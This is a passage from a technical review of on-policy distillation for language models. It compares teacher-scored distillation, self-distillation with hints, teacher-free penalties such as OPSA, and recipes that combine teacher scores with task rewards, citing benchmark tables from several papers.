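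The same accounting problem affects the Qwen3 results mentioned at the start, in which on-policy distillation beat reinforcement learning on AIME'24 with a tenth of the GPU hours. Both runs started from a score of 55.0%. Distillation also scored higher on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions (63.3% to 61.3%). The GPU hours exclude the teacher's own training, so these figures show only that distillation takes little compute to pass on an ability the teacher already has.

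Distillation can also restore what reinforcement learning taught a model earlier. Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chat data, and its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. Distilling from the original model then raised the score to 83%, without using a reward or losing the new knowledge.

In another experiment, the student trained on a single mathematics problem about a limit, generating 5,120 attempts over 20 steps. It roughly matched the reward-trained teacher's score on AIME'24. One limit problem cannot cover the rest of competition mathematics, so the improvement must have come from the teacher's probabilities, from abilities the base model already had, or from both. The second possibility matters because some evidence suggests that the content of the teacher's probabilities may be less important than it seems.

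### Showing the teacher the answer

A teacher doesn't need to have learned from rewards if it can read the answer. In self-distillation with extra information, the teacher is the same model as the student, but its context includes something that the student doesn't see. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, applied this to mathematics:

1. The student reads a problem and writes an attempt.
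2. The program gives a frozen copy of the original model the same problem, a reference solution, and an instruction to understand the solution and then solve the problem in its own way.
3. The program adds the student's attempt to the copy's context, as though the copy had written it. The copy generates no text. It only supplies its next-token probabilities at each point in the attempt.
4. The student trains to match those probabilities without seeing the solution.

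In the sandbox, the extra information could be the correct patch. A model that has just read "round up" in that patch will assign a low probability to the start of a padding edit, even if it would probably have made that edit without the patch.

The answer acts like an implied reward here too. Write $h$ for the extra information. If the model's probabilities obey the ordinary rules of probability, Bayes' theorem gives

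$$\log\frac{p_0(y\mid x,h)}{p_0(y\mid x)}=\log p_0(h\mid x,y)-\log p_0(h\mid x).$$

The left-hand side is the total score for an attempt at the start of training. The right-hand side is how much the attempt raises the model's probability of the reference solution, and its last term is again constant for each prompt. Suppose the model assigns the correct patch a probability of 20% given only the bug report, 40% given the report and an attempt that rounds up, and 5% given the report and an attempt that pads. The first attempt scores +0.69 and the second scores −1.39.

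Unlike a test result, this implied reward is high when an attempt points towards the reference solution, whether or not the attempt works. A broken repair that closely resembles the patch could therefore score higher than a correct one of a quite different kind. Language models' probabilities also satisfy Bayes' theorem only roughly, so the formula is more useful for explaining the score than for calculating it.

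Zhao and colleagues compared three ways to use the same solutions. Supervised fine-tuning copied them, reinforcement learning checked the student's final answers against them, and self-distillation showed them to the teacher. These are average scores over four mathematics competitions for Qwen3 models of different sizes:

| Training | 8 billion | 4 billion | 1.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 48.3 | 28.8 |
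| Supervised fine-tuning | 50.0 | 49.6 | 28.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 51.3 | 49.6 | 30.5 |
| Self-distillation | 52.2 | 50.4 | 30.0 |

Zhao and colleagues report that self-distillation matched reinforcement learning but did not significantly beat it. The scores somewhat overstate the performance of all three methods, because the researchers tested each run every 100 steps and reported its best result on each competition. Self-distillation had a clearer advantage in a separate comparison with the 4-billion-parameter model, where it needed 8 to 12 times fewer generated tokens for similar performance. The smallest model gained less, possibly because it couldn't make good use of the solutions.

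The comparison also shows that using outcome information does not by itself make a method reinforcement learning. All three methods used the same correct answers, so if that were enough, fine-tuning on worked solutions would be reinforcement learning too. Of the three, only reinforcement learning has an update that depends on whether the student's own attempt reached the right answer. Zhao and colleagues stopped self-distillation's attempts after one or two thousand tokens, compared with 16,000 for reinforcement learning, so many of them probably had no final answer to check. Such a run has no task reward, but it still uses information about outcomes through the correct answers.

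### Hints from successful runs

For tasks with many turns, the extra information can be a record of how another model succeeded. Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (*Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, 2026) collected successful runs by a DeepSeek model and turned the shortest one for each task into a hint. A hint could be the full list of tool calls, the tool names without their arguments, or a summary written by the model being trained. Collecting these runs required checking which ones succeeded, so even the tool names alone carry outcome information.

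They tested two methods, both of which also use the environment's task reward. In the simpler one, the student acts without a hint and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}[R(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,h)\big),$$

treating the hinted copy as fixed. Penaloza and colleagues call this on-policy self-distillation, the same name that Zhao and colleagues use for their method without a reward. An inspector who went by the name could easily confuse them.

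In the other method, π-Distill, the hinted model acts. A *teacher objective* trains the model to earn the task reward when it has the hint, while staying close to what it would do without it. A *student objective* trains the model without the hint on the same runs, weighted by their rewards. A setting $\alpha$ divides the training between the two objectives. Because teacher and student share all their parameters, training either one also changes the other.

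The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over three runs. TravelPlanner involves planning trips with tools, and τ-Bench simulates customer service. The students trained on retail tasks but not on airline tasks.

| Training | TravelPlanner | τ-Bench retail | τ-Bench airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 3.4% | 6.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 23.9% | 6.7% |
| Fine-tuning on DeepSeek's runs and reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 32.3% | 29.1% | 8.0% |
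| Self-distillation plus task reward | 37.5% | 27.3% | 14.0% |
| π-Distill, student objective only ($\alpha=0$) | 40.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% |
| π-Distill, both objectives ($\alpha=0.5$) | 41.1% | 30.6% | 7.3% |
| π-Distill, teacher objective only ($\alpha=1$) | 44.1% | 29.7% | 9.3% |

Every method with hints beat plain reinforcement learning. The airline results are noisy because there were only 50 tasks and scores varied by up to six points between runs. The gains depended on the model. For a Llama model that had already learned from DeepSeek's runs, adding the hinted teacher to the reward made almost no difference on TravelPlanner and slightly lowered the retail score.

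More detailed hints were not always better. In self-distillation, the full list of tool calls worked best with both Qwen models on TravelPlanner, but it was the worst kind of hint for Qwen3-8B on the retail tasks. There, the hinted model behaved so differently from the unhinted one that matching it seems to have interfered with learning.

The result for $\alpha=1$ is the most direct case of an outcome reaching the student through the teacher. Only the hinted model receives rewards, and no part of the objective directly updates the unhinted model, yet that model's score on TravelPlanner rose from 23.6% to 44.1%. The sharing can also fail, as it did on τ-Bench when the hints contained only tool names. The hinted model soon learned to ignore them and did worse than plain reinforcement learning.

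These runs count as agentic reinforcement learning by any definition, because the model takes many actions in an environment and trains on a task reward. They show that hints help when added to a reward, but they don't show that hints can replace the reward when the student uses tools over many turns. Gao and colleagues' experiments come closer to testing that, since their teacher was a frozen copy of the student with written guidance. But the guidance only described the general type of task, so it gave the teacher much less information about the outcome than a record of a successful run would have.

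## Whether the student only copies its teacher

Information about outcomes can reach the student through the teacher only if the student learns from what the teacher's probabilities contain. The experiment with a single limit problem left some doubt about whether it does. Ding and Zhang (2026) raise much stronger doubts in *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, where they argue that the usual sampled-token method works largely by lowering the probability of tokens the student was already unlikely to write, which doesn't require a teacher.

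### Unreliable scores on final answers

Ding and Zhang first checked how often a teacher's scores agree with an answer checker. They looked only at the tokens of the final answer, because there is no reference for how good each intermediate step is. They call a score *noisy* if the teacher gives a negative advantage to a correct answer or a positive one to a wrong answer. The student was Qwen3-1.7B with thinking mode, which makes it reason at length before answering, switched off. They scored one correct and one wrong attempt at each of 500 mathematics problems.

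The noise rate was 30.6% for a teacher with 4 billion parameters, 34.7% for one with 30 billion and 50.6% for one with 235 billion. The smallest teacher penalised 20.4% of the correct answers and rewarded 40.8% of the wrong ones. The largest penalised 97.8% of the correct answers and 96.6% of the wrong ones, so its scores on these tokens barely distinguished correct answers from wrong ones.

Noise in the rollouts' scores hardly affected learning. Ding and Zhang trained one student on all its rollouts, another only on rollouts with noisy scores, and a third only on the rest. All three reached similar scores on AIME 2024 after a similar number of updates.

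This is weaker evidence against the teacher than it appears. The filter classifies a whole rollout by its last few tokens, so a "noisy" rollout may still contain many good scores on the reasoning. A teacher's score is also least informative at the final answer, as in the frying pan example. Scores over whole rollouts look more informative. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues averaged the teacher's scores over every token in a rollout. A randomly chosen correct rollout had a higher average than a randomly chosen wrong one about 73% of the time with one teacher and 75% with another.

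### A fixed penalty in place of the teacher

Ding and Zhang then looked for the tokens that drive the improvement. About half of all tokens had advantages smaller than 0.0001 in absolute value, mostly because the student was already confident and the teacher agreed. Training on only the tokens the student found most probable barely helped, whether with the real advantages or random numbers. Training on only the least probable fifth worked about as well as training on all tokens.

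The key experiment kept only the least probable fifth of tokens, dropped the teacher, and gave each one a fixed advantage of −0.5. The student improved about as much as it did under ordinary distillation. When the advantage was fixed at +0.2 instead, the student's responses shrank to almost nothing within 40 updates, and it then wrote mostly garbled text.

It may seem strange that a student can learn anything from a constant. If every token the student might write in a state got the same advantage, the updates would average out to zero, because the probabilities must add up to 1. The learning therefore has to come from the choice of tokens. Let $L$ be the set of tokens in state $s$ whose probability falls below the cutoff. Holding that set fixed, the average update is

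$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p_\theta}\big[-0.5\cdot\mathbf{1}[a\in L]\;\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(a\mid s)\big]=-0.5\,\nabla_\theta\,p_\theta(L\mid s),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[a\in L]$ is 1 for tokens in $L$ and 0 for the rest. The penalty lowers the total probability of unlikely tokens. A positive advantage raises it, which fits the garbled text.

Whether the fixed penalty helps depends on the probabilities the student already assigns. Suppose a student assigns 90% probability to rounding the page count up, which is the right edit, 7% to padding the list and 3% to cutting it short. If it samples the padding edit, the penalty lowers that edit's logit by 0.47 and raises the logit for rounding up by 0.45. But the earlier student assigned rounding up only 1%. If that student sampled rounding up, the teacher's score would raise that edit's logit by 4.51, while the fixed penalty would lower it by 0.50.

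### Scores without a teacher

Ding and Zhang turned the fixed penalty into a method called On-Policy Self-Adaptation, or OPSA:

1. The student writes one attempt at each problem, and nobody checks the answer.
2. The program selects the 20% of tokens in the attempt to which the student gave the lowest probability.
3. It gives each selected token a penalty that depends on how undecided the student was at that point.
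4. It makes an ordinary policy-gradient update.

If $H_i$ is the entropy of the student's next-token probabilities at token $i$, and $H_{\min}$ and $H_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest entropies among the selected tokens, the advantage is

$$A_i=-\frac12-\frac12\cdot\frac{H_i-H_{\min}}{H_{\max}-H_{\min}}.$$

It ranges from −0.5 where the student was most certain to −1 where it was least certain. Reversing this relationship made training unstable and gave slightly worse results than a constant value.

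The table shows averages over three mathematics competitions for Qwen3-1.7B. In the last column, a problem counts as solved if any of 32 attempts was right.

| Training | Thinking mode | Average score | Solved within 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Off | 9.6% | 31.1% |
| Reinforcement learning on checked answers | Off | 24.8% | 54.4% |
| Distillation from a 4-billion teacher | Off | 22.2% | 54.4% |
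| Self-distillation with extra information | Off | 23.6% | 56.7% |
| OPSA | Off | 35.8% | 65.6% |
| None | On | 35.2% | 71.1% |
| OPSA | On | 40.7% | 72.2% |

OPSA clearly beat the methods that used a teacher, a reward or an answer. But switching on the model's thinking mode without any OPSA training gave almost the same average score, so OPSA may have mostly recovered a way of reasoning that the model already had. The gains were smaller for models with no thinking mode to switch on. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-1.7B rose by 35 points and Qwen3-4B by 39, compared with 7 for Olmo3-7B-Instruct, which has no thinking mode, and 5 for Olmo3-7B-Think, which always uses one. Ding and Zhang see the Olmo instruct model's longer, more reflective answers as a sign that OPSA does more than restore a hidden mode.

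OPSA may also encourage long answers because it divides an attempt's penalties by the number of selected tokens. Each selected token in a 1,000-token attempt therefore counts ten times as much as one in a 10,000-token attempt, and the student can reduce the penalty on each token by writing more. A positive advantage would favour short answers for the same reason. This matches the fixed-advantage experiment, where responses grew to about 12,000 tokens (the training limit) with the negative advantage and shrank to nothing with the positive one.

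Longer answers alone don't seem to explain the gains, though. Ding and Zhang made the distilled student continue each answer after the word "wait" until it had written about as much as the OPSA student. Its AIME 2024 score stayed at about 32%, compared with 49% for OPSA. This control is imperfect, because a student forced to keep writing may use the extra text less well than one that learned to write long answers.

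The study's main limit is that Ding and Zhang analysed noise, tokens and fixed advantages with only one small student, on mathematics, and measured progress largely on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. They tested OPSA itself more broadly, on five models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They also trained two of these on programming problems, and Qwen3-4B's score on LiveCodeBench rose from 25.7% to 37.6%. They caution that OPSA may not help larger models or those whose probabilities are already very concentrated, and that it may not greatly expand the range of problems a model can solve. None of their tests involved tools or many turns.

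### Teachers that undo earlier training

Li and colleagues found that the choice of teacher matters a great deal, which suggests that suppressing unlikely tokens is not the whole explanation. They propose two conditions for success.

Their first condition is that the student and teacher reason in compatible ways, which they measure by how many of the two models' 16 most probable next tokens are the same. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with each of two 4-billion-parameter teachers that had broadly similar scores. One was a base model after reinforcement learning, and the other was the standard Qwen3-4B with thinking switched off. The first teacher had more of its most probable tokens in common with the student, and its student scored higher. The overlap with the second teacher eventually caught up, but its student's score did not. Fine-tuning a student on the second teacher's solutions before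 distillation raised both the initial overlap and the final score.

The second condition is that the teacher has learned something the student hasn't. DeepSeek's R1-Distill 1.5-billion-parameter model improved little when its teacher was R1-Distill-7B, which had been trained on the same data. It improved much more when the teacher was a version of the 7-billion-parameter model that had undergone further reinforcement learning. A similar comparison with Qwen models gave the same result.

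The strongest evidence for copying comes from running distillation in reverse. JustRL-1.5B is R1-Distill-1.5B after reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues used JustRL-1.5B as the student and its earlier version as the teacher, and the student lost almost everything it had gained from reinforcement learning. The student fell to about the same level when R1-Distill-7B was the teacher, even though R1-Distill-7B scored slightly higher than the student did at the start. Suppressing unlikely tokens would not by itself return a model to its earlier level, so the student must have copied the teachers' way of reasoning, though not their scores.

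Li and colleagues also found that this copying happens mainly on tokens that both models consider likely. They compared the 16 tokens each model ranked most likely. The student did about as well when the training loss covered only the tokens on both lists as when it covered the student's whole list. Using only tokens on just one list worked much less well. In successful training, the overlap between the lists rose from about 72% to over 91%.

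On-policy distillation may not extend cleanly to agents working on long tasks. When a teacher took over after the first 1,000 tokens of a long student attempt, it beat the student's continuation by 37 percentage points. After 16,000 tokens, its advantage was only 2 points. Training worked best with attempts limited to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens, and became unstable in its later stages with limits of 10,000 and 15,000. At 15,000, the instability began near the end of the attempts and spread towards the beginning. These experiments used only mathematics, so applying the results to agents is an extrapolation, although it fits the trouble some researchers had with long histories in text games.

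### Do the two studies conflict?

Li and colleagues locate the learning in likely tokens and Ding and Zhang in unlikely ones, an apparent conflict that arises because they measure likelihood differently. When the student is undecided between several good words, a word with a 15% probability can be on both models' top-16 lists and still be among the least probable fifth of the tokens the student writes. Ding and Zhang found that training on only the bottom tenth, which is almost entirely tokens that were not the student's first choice, worked much worse than training on the bottom fifth.

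The attempts also differed in length. Ding and Zhang let the student write up to 12,000 tokens, while most of the experiments by Li and colleagues stopped at about 7,000. If the teacher's feedback is less useful late in a long attempt, self-sharpening could account for more of the gain when attempts are longer.

The claims about what drives improvement are harder to reconcile. Ding and Zhang compared the fixed penalty with a teacher that helped their student, but their result doesn't explain why other teachers fail. An obvious test would be to train R1-Distill-1.5B with the fixed penalty and compare the result with students trained by the good and bad teachers that Li and colleagues used. No one seems to have published that test or an independent replication of the fixed-penalty experiment.

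Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty*, offer a partial reconciliation. They asked whether the "new knowledge" in a good teacher is simply the ability to solve more of the training problems. For each student, they trained on 7,000 problems that both of its teachers solved, and separately on 7,000 that neither solved. The table shows the change in the student's average score over six competitions:

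| Student | Teacher | Both teachers right | Both teachers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | JustRL-1.5B | +4.4 | +6.1 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning | +13.4 | +13.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | +0.2 | +1.2 |

So the choice of teacher matters a lot, even though it makes little difference whether the teacher can solve the training problems. This fits the evidence that students copy a general way of reasoning and that noisy scores on answers have little effect on them.

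Yang and colleagues then built a teacher out of R1-Distill-1.5B itself. At each position, they sharpened or flattened its token probabilities to match the spread of JustRL-1.5B's, while keeping its own ranking of the tokens. After 100 updates, this teacher had improved the student by 2.2 points, compared with 4.8 when JustRL-1.5B was the teacher. Nearly half of the gain was therefore possible without changing the ranking. This resembles OPSA, except that a reward-trained model determined how spread out the probabilities should be at each position. The experiments covered only mathematics and two small students, so the proportion could be quite different elsewhere.

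### Skills the student did not have

Researchers can't easily tell copying from sharpening by competition scores, because nobody knows exactly what a pretrained model can already do. In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, Tang and Yang (2026) cite both studies as conflicting accounts and use an artificial task to control what the student knows.

In this task, a "fact" is a table of random answers for pairs of digits. Because the answers are random, the student has to memorise each one. The "skill" is combining table lookups in the right order. The student first learned 20 tables and how to chain them, as in $((a\circ b)\circ c)\circ d$. It rarely solved branching problems such as $(a\circ b)\circ(c\circ d)$, where it has to keep one result while it works out another. One teacher then learned to solve branching problems, and another learned five new tables.

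Averaged over four models, students of the first teacher solved 79.1% of branching problems with structures that neither student nor teacher had trained on. When the teacher was an unchanged copy of the student, the figure was 0.7%. Students of the second teacher correctly answered only 13.1% of single lookups in the new tables.

This is good evidence that a teacher can transfer a skill the student hardly had. Tang and Yang didn't report testing OPSA, but it would probably fail here. A student that knows only chains tends to work from left to right, so its most probable next step on a branching problem is often wrong, and penalising its less probable steps would reinforce the mistake.

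The facts failed to transfer mainly because reverse KL barely raises the student's probability for a correct entry when that probability starts very low, as with the 1% chance of rounding up. *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (2026) describes the same problem in single-token updates. Switching to forward KL raised accuracy on new tables from 11% to 54% for Qwen3-4B and from 33% to 94% for Gemma-2-2B. The results were almost the same when the teacher wrote the training text, so using the student's own rollouts did not help it learn facts.

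A test in ordinary language showed a similar but weaker pattern. Distillation from a teacher that scored 43.8% on 201 competition problems raised a Qwen3-4B student's score from 17.4% to 23.9%. On questions about events in 2026, the student fell from 11.3% to 9.6%, although its teacher scored 84.6%.

### Giving the untrained model more attempts

Researchers often test for sharpening by letting models try each problem many times. If training only makes good answers more frequent, the untrained model should catch up given enough attempts. *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports that the distilled student's lead persisted or grew with more attempts in some settings, while the untrained model overtook it in others.

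*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) favours the sharpening account and concludes that the teacher guides the student towards correct reasoning without raising the limit of what the student can do. In its experiments, the strongest teacher was the least effective, and the best predictor of success was whether a teacher gave higher probabilities to correct attempts than to wrong ones. This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that a failing teacher distinguished correct attempts from wrong ones about as well as a successful teacher did.

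Testing a model with many attempts per problem can also make recovered abilities look new. OPSA doubled the share of problems that Qwen3-1.7B solved within 32 attempts, but the model had solved even more before this training when its thinking mode was on.

### What each answer implies

If self-sharpening explains most of the gains, developers can improve a model on its own rollouts with neither a task reward nor a teacher. OPSA already does this in mathematics and programming, and Ding and Zhang describe it as a reinforcement learning method. An inspector who looked for an answer checker or a second model's scores would find neither in an OPSA run. Such a run would be limited by what the student can already do under the right conditions, and the student's ordinary scores may greatly understate that ability.

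If the gains are mostly transfer, the teacher limits what the student learns, and testing the teacher would roughly predict how well the student will perform. The limit isn't exact, because some students slightly outperformed their teachers when developers scaled up the implied reward. The teacher's score can also mislead. In the reverse experiments, a teacher with a higher score made its student worse.

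Neither answer has much support yet for agents, because the student in these experiments writes text without using tools. In a sandbox, a student's least probable commands might include typos and commands that delete the repository, which a fixed penalty would usefully suppress. But they might also include the one command that fixes the bug, and the program can't distinguish it from the mistakes without a teacher or a test result.

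## Recipes that combine teacher scores with task rewards

Many developers use both a teacher and task rewards to train agents. Some train several specialist models on task rewards and then distil them into one student. Others add a teacher's scores to the reinforcement learning loss, or distil first and train on rewards afterwards. An inspector who correctly classifies one stage of training could still misjudge how the developer trained the model as a whole.

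### Many specialists, one student

When one model trains on rewards for mathematics, instruction-following and software repair at the same time, progress in one area can undo progress in another. Multi-teacher on-policy distillation tries to avoid this by giving each area its own model. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, describe the version used at Xiaomi, which has three stages:

1. The developer fine-tunes a base model on a broad range of examples.
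2. Copies of that model become specialists, each trained on one area with reinforcement learning. The software specialist works in code sandboxes for up to 50 turns per task.
3. Another copy becomes the student. It makes one attempt at each task, and the specialist for that area scores every token.

The third stage has no task reward in its loss. Each token's advantage is the usual log ratio, limited to the range −5 to 5. In the paging example, a specialist that had already learned from test results would score the student's commands as the student worked on the bug.

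Ma and colleagues compared this with other ways to combine skills, using a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The last column shows how much of the gap between the fine-tuned model and the specialists each method closed, averaged over the three areas.

| Training | Mathematics | Instructions | Software issues | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 50.0 | 63.4 | 35.8 | 0% |
| The specialist for each area | 59.2 | 87.0 | 51.2 | 100% |
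| Reinforcement learning on all areas at once | 58.2 | 84.8 | 48.8 | 88% |
| Reinforcement learning on one area after another | 55.2 | 86.5 | 47.8 | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' rollouts | 57.5 | 87.2 | 45.8 | 82% |
| Multi-teacher distillation | 58.4 | 85.9 | 50.4 | 94% |

Multi-teacher distillation performed best overall, but on software repair it beat joint reinforcement learning by only eight issues out of 500, in a single test run. Ma and colleagues report that the student needed only 25,000 to 30,000 attempts to approach the specialists in instruction-following and software repair, whereas joint reinforcement learning needed 150,000 to 180,000 in each area. That comparison excludes the specialists' own training, which took about as many attempts as the joint run. The clearer benefit is organisational, because separate teams can train the specialists in parallel and a failed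 run forces only one team to start again.

The teachers also need to be closely related to the student. When Ma and colleagues replaced the mathematics specialist with a much larger Qwen3 model, the student's mathematics score fell to 48.6, below its starting score. With a loss that used the teacher's 64 most likely tokens, the score fell below 1%. Developers therefore have a reason to train their own specialists with rewards instead of using a stronger model as the teacher.

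*Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) reports that, across three sizes of Qwen3.5 model, a student with several teachers did no better than one taught by the best single specialist. The instruction-following teacher's scores varied several times more than the mathematics teacher's, so they dominated the updates, and reducing their influence helped.

### Adding the two signals

A developer can also use a teacher and a reward in the same update. The simplest combined loss is

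$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{reward}}(\theta)+\lambda\,L_{\text{teacher}}(\theta),$$

where $\lambda$ controls how much the teacher counts. The reward part is often GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares several attempts at the same task and divides each reward's distance from the average by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts at the paging bug pass the tests, every token in a passing attempt gets an advantage of +1.73, and every token in a failing one gets −0.58.

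Another option is to combine the signals inside the advantage:

$$A_t=\log\frac{q(y_t\mid s_t)}{p_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}+\alpha\,A_{\text{reward}}.$$

In the failed sandbox attempt, the teacher gave +0.34 to opening the right file and −3.0 to the padding edit. With $\alpha=1$, the totals are −0.24 and −3.58, so the update discourages opening the right file despite its positive teacher score. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.25 raises the total for opening the file to about +0.20, so when the two signals disagree, the weight determines whether the update encourages or discourages an action.

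If all eight attempts fail, every reward advantage is zero, so the training signal comes only from the teacher's scores. The model can therefore learn from rewards on some bugs and only from the teacher on others in the same run.

### A gate on the teacher's scores

*Self-Distilled Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) adds a teacher term to GRPO. Its method, SDAR, uses self-distillation, and the teacher is the student model given a *skill*, a short written guide to the type of task. In a preliminary test, the teacher gave more than half of the student's tokens a lower probability than the student did. Some of those tokens were presumably mistakes, but the skill could also have been irrelevant, or the model might have failed to use it well. Lu and colleagues therefore trust the teacher more when it raises a token's probability than when it lowers it.

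They do this with a *gate*, a number between 0 and 1 for each token. If $\Delta_t$ is the teacher's log probability minus the student's, the gate and the teacher term are

$$g_t=\frac{1}{1+e^{-5\Delta_t}},\qquad L_{\text{teacher}}=\text{average of } g_t\,\big(\log q(y_t)-\log p_\theta(y_t)\big).$$

The program treats the gate and the teacher's probability as fixed, so the teacher affects the update only through the gate. The gate is 0.85 for opening the right file and nearly zero for the padding edit. The teacher term reinforces opening the file but barely affects the padding edit, so the penalty for that edit must come from the reward.

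To an ordinary reinforcement learning update, SDAR adds a term equivalent to supervised fine-tuning on the student's own tokens, with each token weighted by a gate that increases with the teacher's score. This term never directly lowers the probability of a token the student wrote, but tokens with small gates still become less likely on average as others become more likely.

Lu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.01. Performance fell sharply at 0.1, and at 0.001 the teacher's signal was too weak to help much. Skill quality also mattered. For a 7-billion-parameter model on WebShop, skills chosen by keyword raised success by 10.2 points over GRPO alone, while randomly chosen skills raised it by only 1.0.

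### Hints from the student's own attempts

Two related methods replace the skill library with lessons from the student's own attempts. In *OPID* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads each finished attempt and writes one general hint, plus specific hints for any critical steps. After the failed sandbox attempt, the hint for the second turn might be "change the rounding, not the data". The program then scores the student's original tokens with and without the hint and adds the weighted difference to the reward advantage. There is no gate, so tokens that the hint makes less likely count as much as those it makes more likely.

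In *SEED* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the student writes the hints itself. It first learns to do this from hints that an outside model, GLM-5.2, wrote for up to 1,440 recorded attempts. During reinforcement learning, the latest version of the student acts, analyses its own attempts and serves as the teacher, whose scores pass through SDAR's gate.

In both methods, the model that writes the hints can see whether the attempt succeeded, so task outcomes would still influence the student even without the reward term in the loss.

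The table shows success rates for Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion. The ALFWorld figures are unweighted averages over its six task types, recalculated from the published results. The published averages for OPID and SEED are also unweighted, but those for the other approaches appear to be weighted differently.

| Training | ALFWorld 3B | ALFWorld 7B | ALFWorld 1.7B | WebShop 3B | WebShop 7B | WebShop 1.7B |
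|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 10% | 13% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Hinted teacher only | 23% | 30% | 13% | 3% | 2% | 9% |
| Reward only (GRPO) | 71% | 80% | 42% | 63% | 73% | 38% |
| Both, without a gate | 79% | 78% | 33% | 66% | 77% | 38% |
| SDAR | 80% | 84% | 48% | 68% | 83% | 59% |
| OPID | 84% | 90% | 59% | 74% | 80% | 65% |
| SEED | 92% | 96% | 92% | 79% | 78% | 77% |

Removing the reward hurts performance far more than removing the teacher. On questions that require a search engine, training with only the teacher reduced the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 31.7% to zero. But this teacher was a weak model with a hint. Wang and colleagues trained a student of the same size without a task reward, using a teacher already trained on ALFWorld, and it did far better on that game. The teacher-only runs also lacked SDAR's gate, so they don't show how the gated term would perform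 alone.

The gains from combining the signals are less certain than they appear in the table. The three studies share several authors and report identical numbers for the older methods, so they are not independent replications. WebShop has only 128 test tasks. With the 3-billion-parameter model, SDAR beats GRPO by 7 points on search questions, but most of that gain comes from one of the seven question sets, on which GRPO did much worse than the untrained model. The average gain on the other six is about 1.5 points.

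SEED's ablations also suggest that its teacher term accounts for only part of its lead. On ALFWorld, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 87% without that term and 86% without the initial training on hints, compared with 92% with both and 71% with GRPO alone. Either addition alone provides most of the improvement, and the initial training is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on an outside model's text. A third ablation replaces the student's own hints with a fixed library, but its results are identical to SDAR's, so it probably lacks the initial training too and doesn't isolate the value of fresh hints.

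Removing OPID's general hints lowered the same model's ALFWorld score from 84% to 74%, and removing its hints for critical steps lowered it to 79%. Using both kinds together at critical steps gave 78%, which was also worse than using the specific hint alone.

### Distillation before rewards

GRPO provides no training signal on a bug that the student never fixes. Distilling first can get the student to the point where some attempts succeed. *JoyInside-VLM-Agent* (2026) uses this order for an agent that plans and selects tools. Text and vision teachers score the student's rollouts, and reinforcement learning then trains the distilled model further. The paper justifies this order with evidence that distillation can help later reinforcement learning even when it barely improves accuracy at first.

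The distillation loss that best prepares a student for reinforcement learning may not be the one that gives the best student right after distillation. In *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026), a student with 0.6 billion parameters scored 42.7% on a mathematics test after training with reverse KL and 34.3% with forward KL. But the forward-KL student caught up during later reinforcement learning, while the reverse-KL student had less varied output and could get worse. Less variety is a problem because GRPO can reinforce a success only if the student produces one. A student that rounds the page count up in 10% of attempts has a 57% chance of doing so at least once in eight attempts, compared with 4% for a student that does so in 0.5% of attempts.

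Developers can also repeat the cycle. Ma and colleagues used their distilled student to train new specialists in mathematics and instruction-following, then distilled again, which closed 99% of the original gap instead of 94%. *GLM-4.5* (2025) describes a similar loop for agents. After reinforcement learning on web search and coding tasks, the developers fine-tuned on the resulting model's responses, then resumed reinforcement learning from the improved starting point.

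### What developers say about released models

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes agentic reinforcement learning before distillation, on data that included 120,000 code tasks, 150,000 search tasks and 50,000 tasks with other tools. The code agents edited files, ran commands and earned rewards from unit tests. In the final stage, specialist models scored the student's outputs. The student's result on SWE-bench Verified rose from 67.8% to 73.4%, close to the specialist's 74.2%. On BrowseComp, a web research test, it reached 45.4%, compared with 51.7% for a teacher trained with supervised fine-tuning.

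It is unclear whether that final stage also used a task reward. The technical report says that Xiaomi combines the teacher's scores with outcome rewards "by default", but it gives no value for $\alpha$, the weight on the outcome rewards. Ma and colleagues describe the same model's distillation with a loss that has no reward term. If $\alpha$ was zero, the student never received a task-reward update, although its teachers received many. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) reports second-hand that the final stage of the later MiMo-V2.5 combines both signals.

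*GLM-5* (2026) uses distillation differently, to restore skills the model lost over several stages of reinforcement learning. The teachers are checkpoints from earlier stages. The loss replaces the reward-based advantage with the teacher's log ratio, but the student has already trained on rewards. The description lists reasoning and general reinforcement learning as sources of the skills to recover, but not agentic reinforcement learning, so it is unclear whether the student practised agent tasks at this stage.

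*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) trained separate experts in areas such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with GRPO, before distilling them into one model. Zhang notes that the student learned from more than ten teachers and matched their full probabilities. It is unclear from the pipeline overview whether the student used tools during distillation or only learned from agent tasks in some other form.

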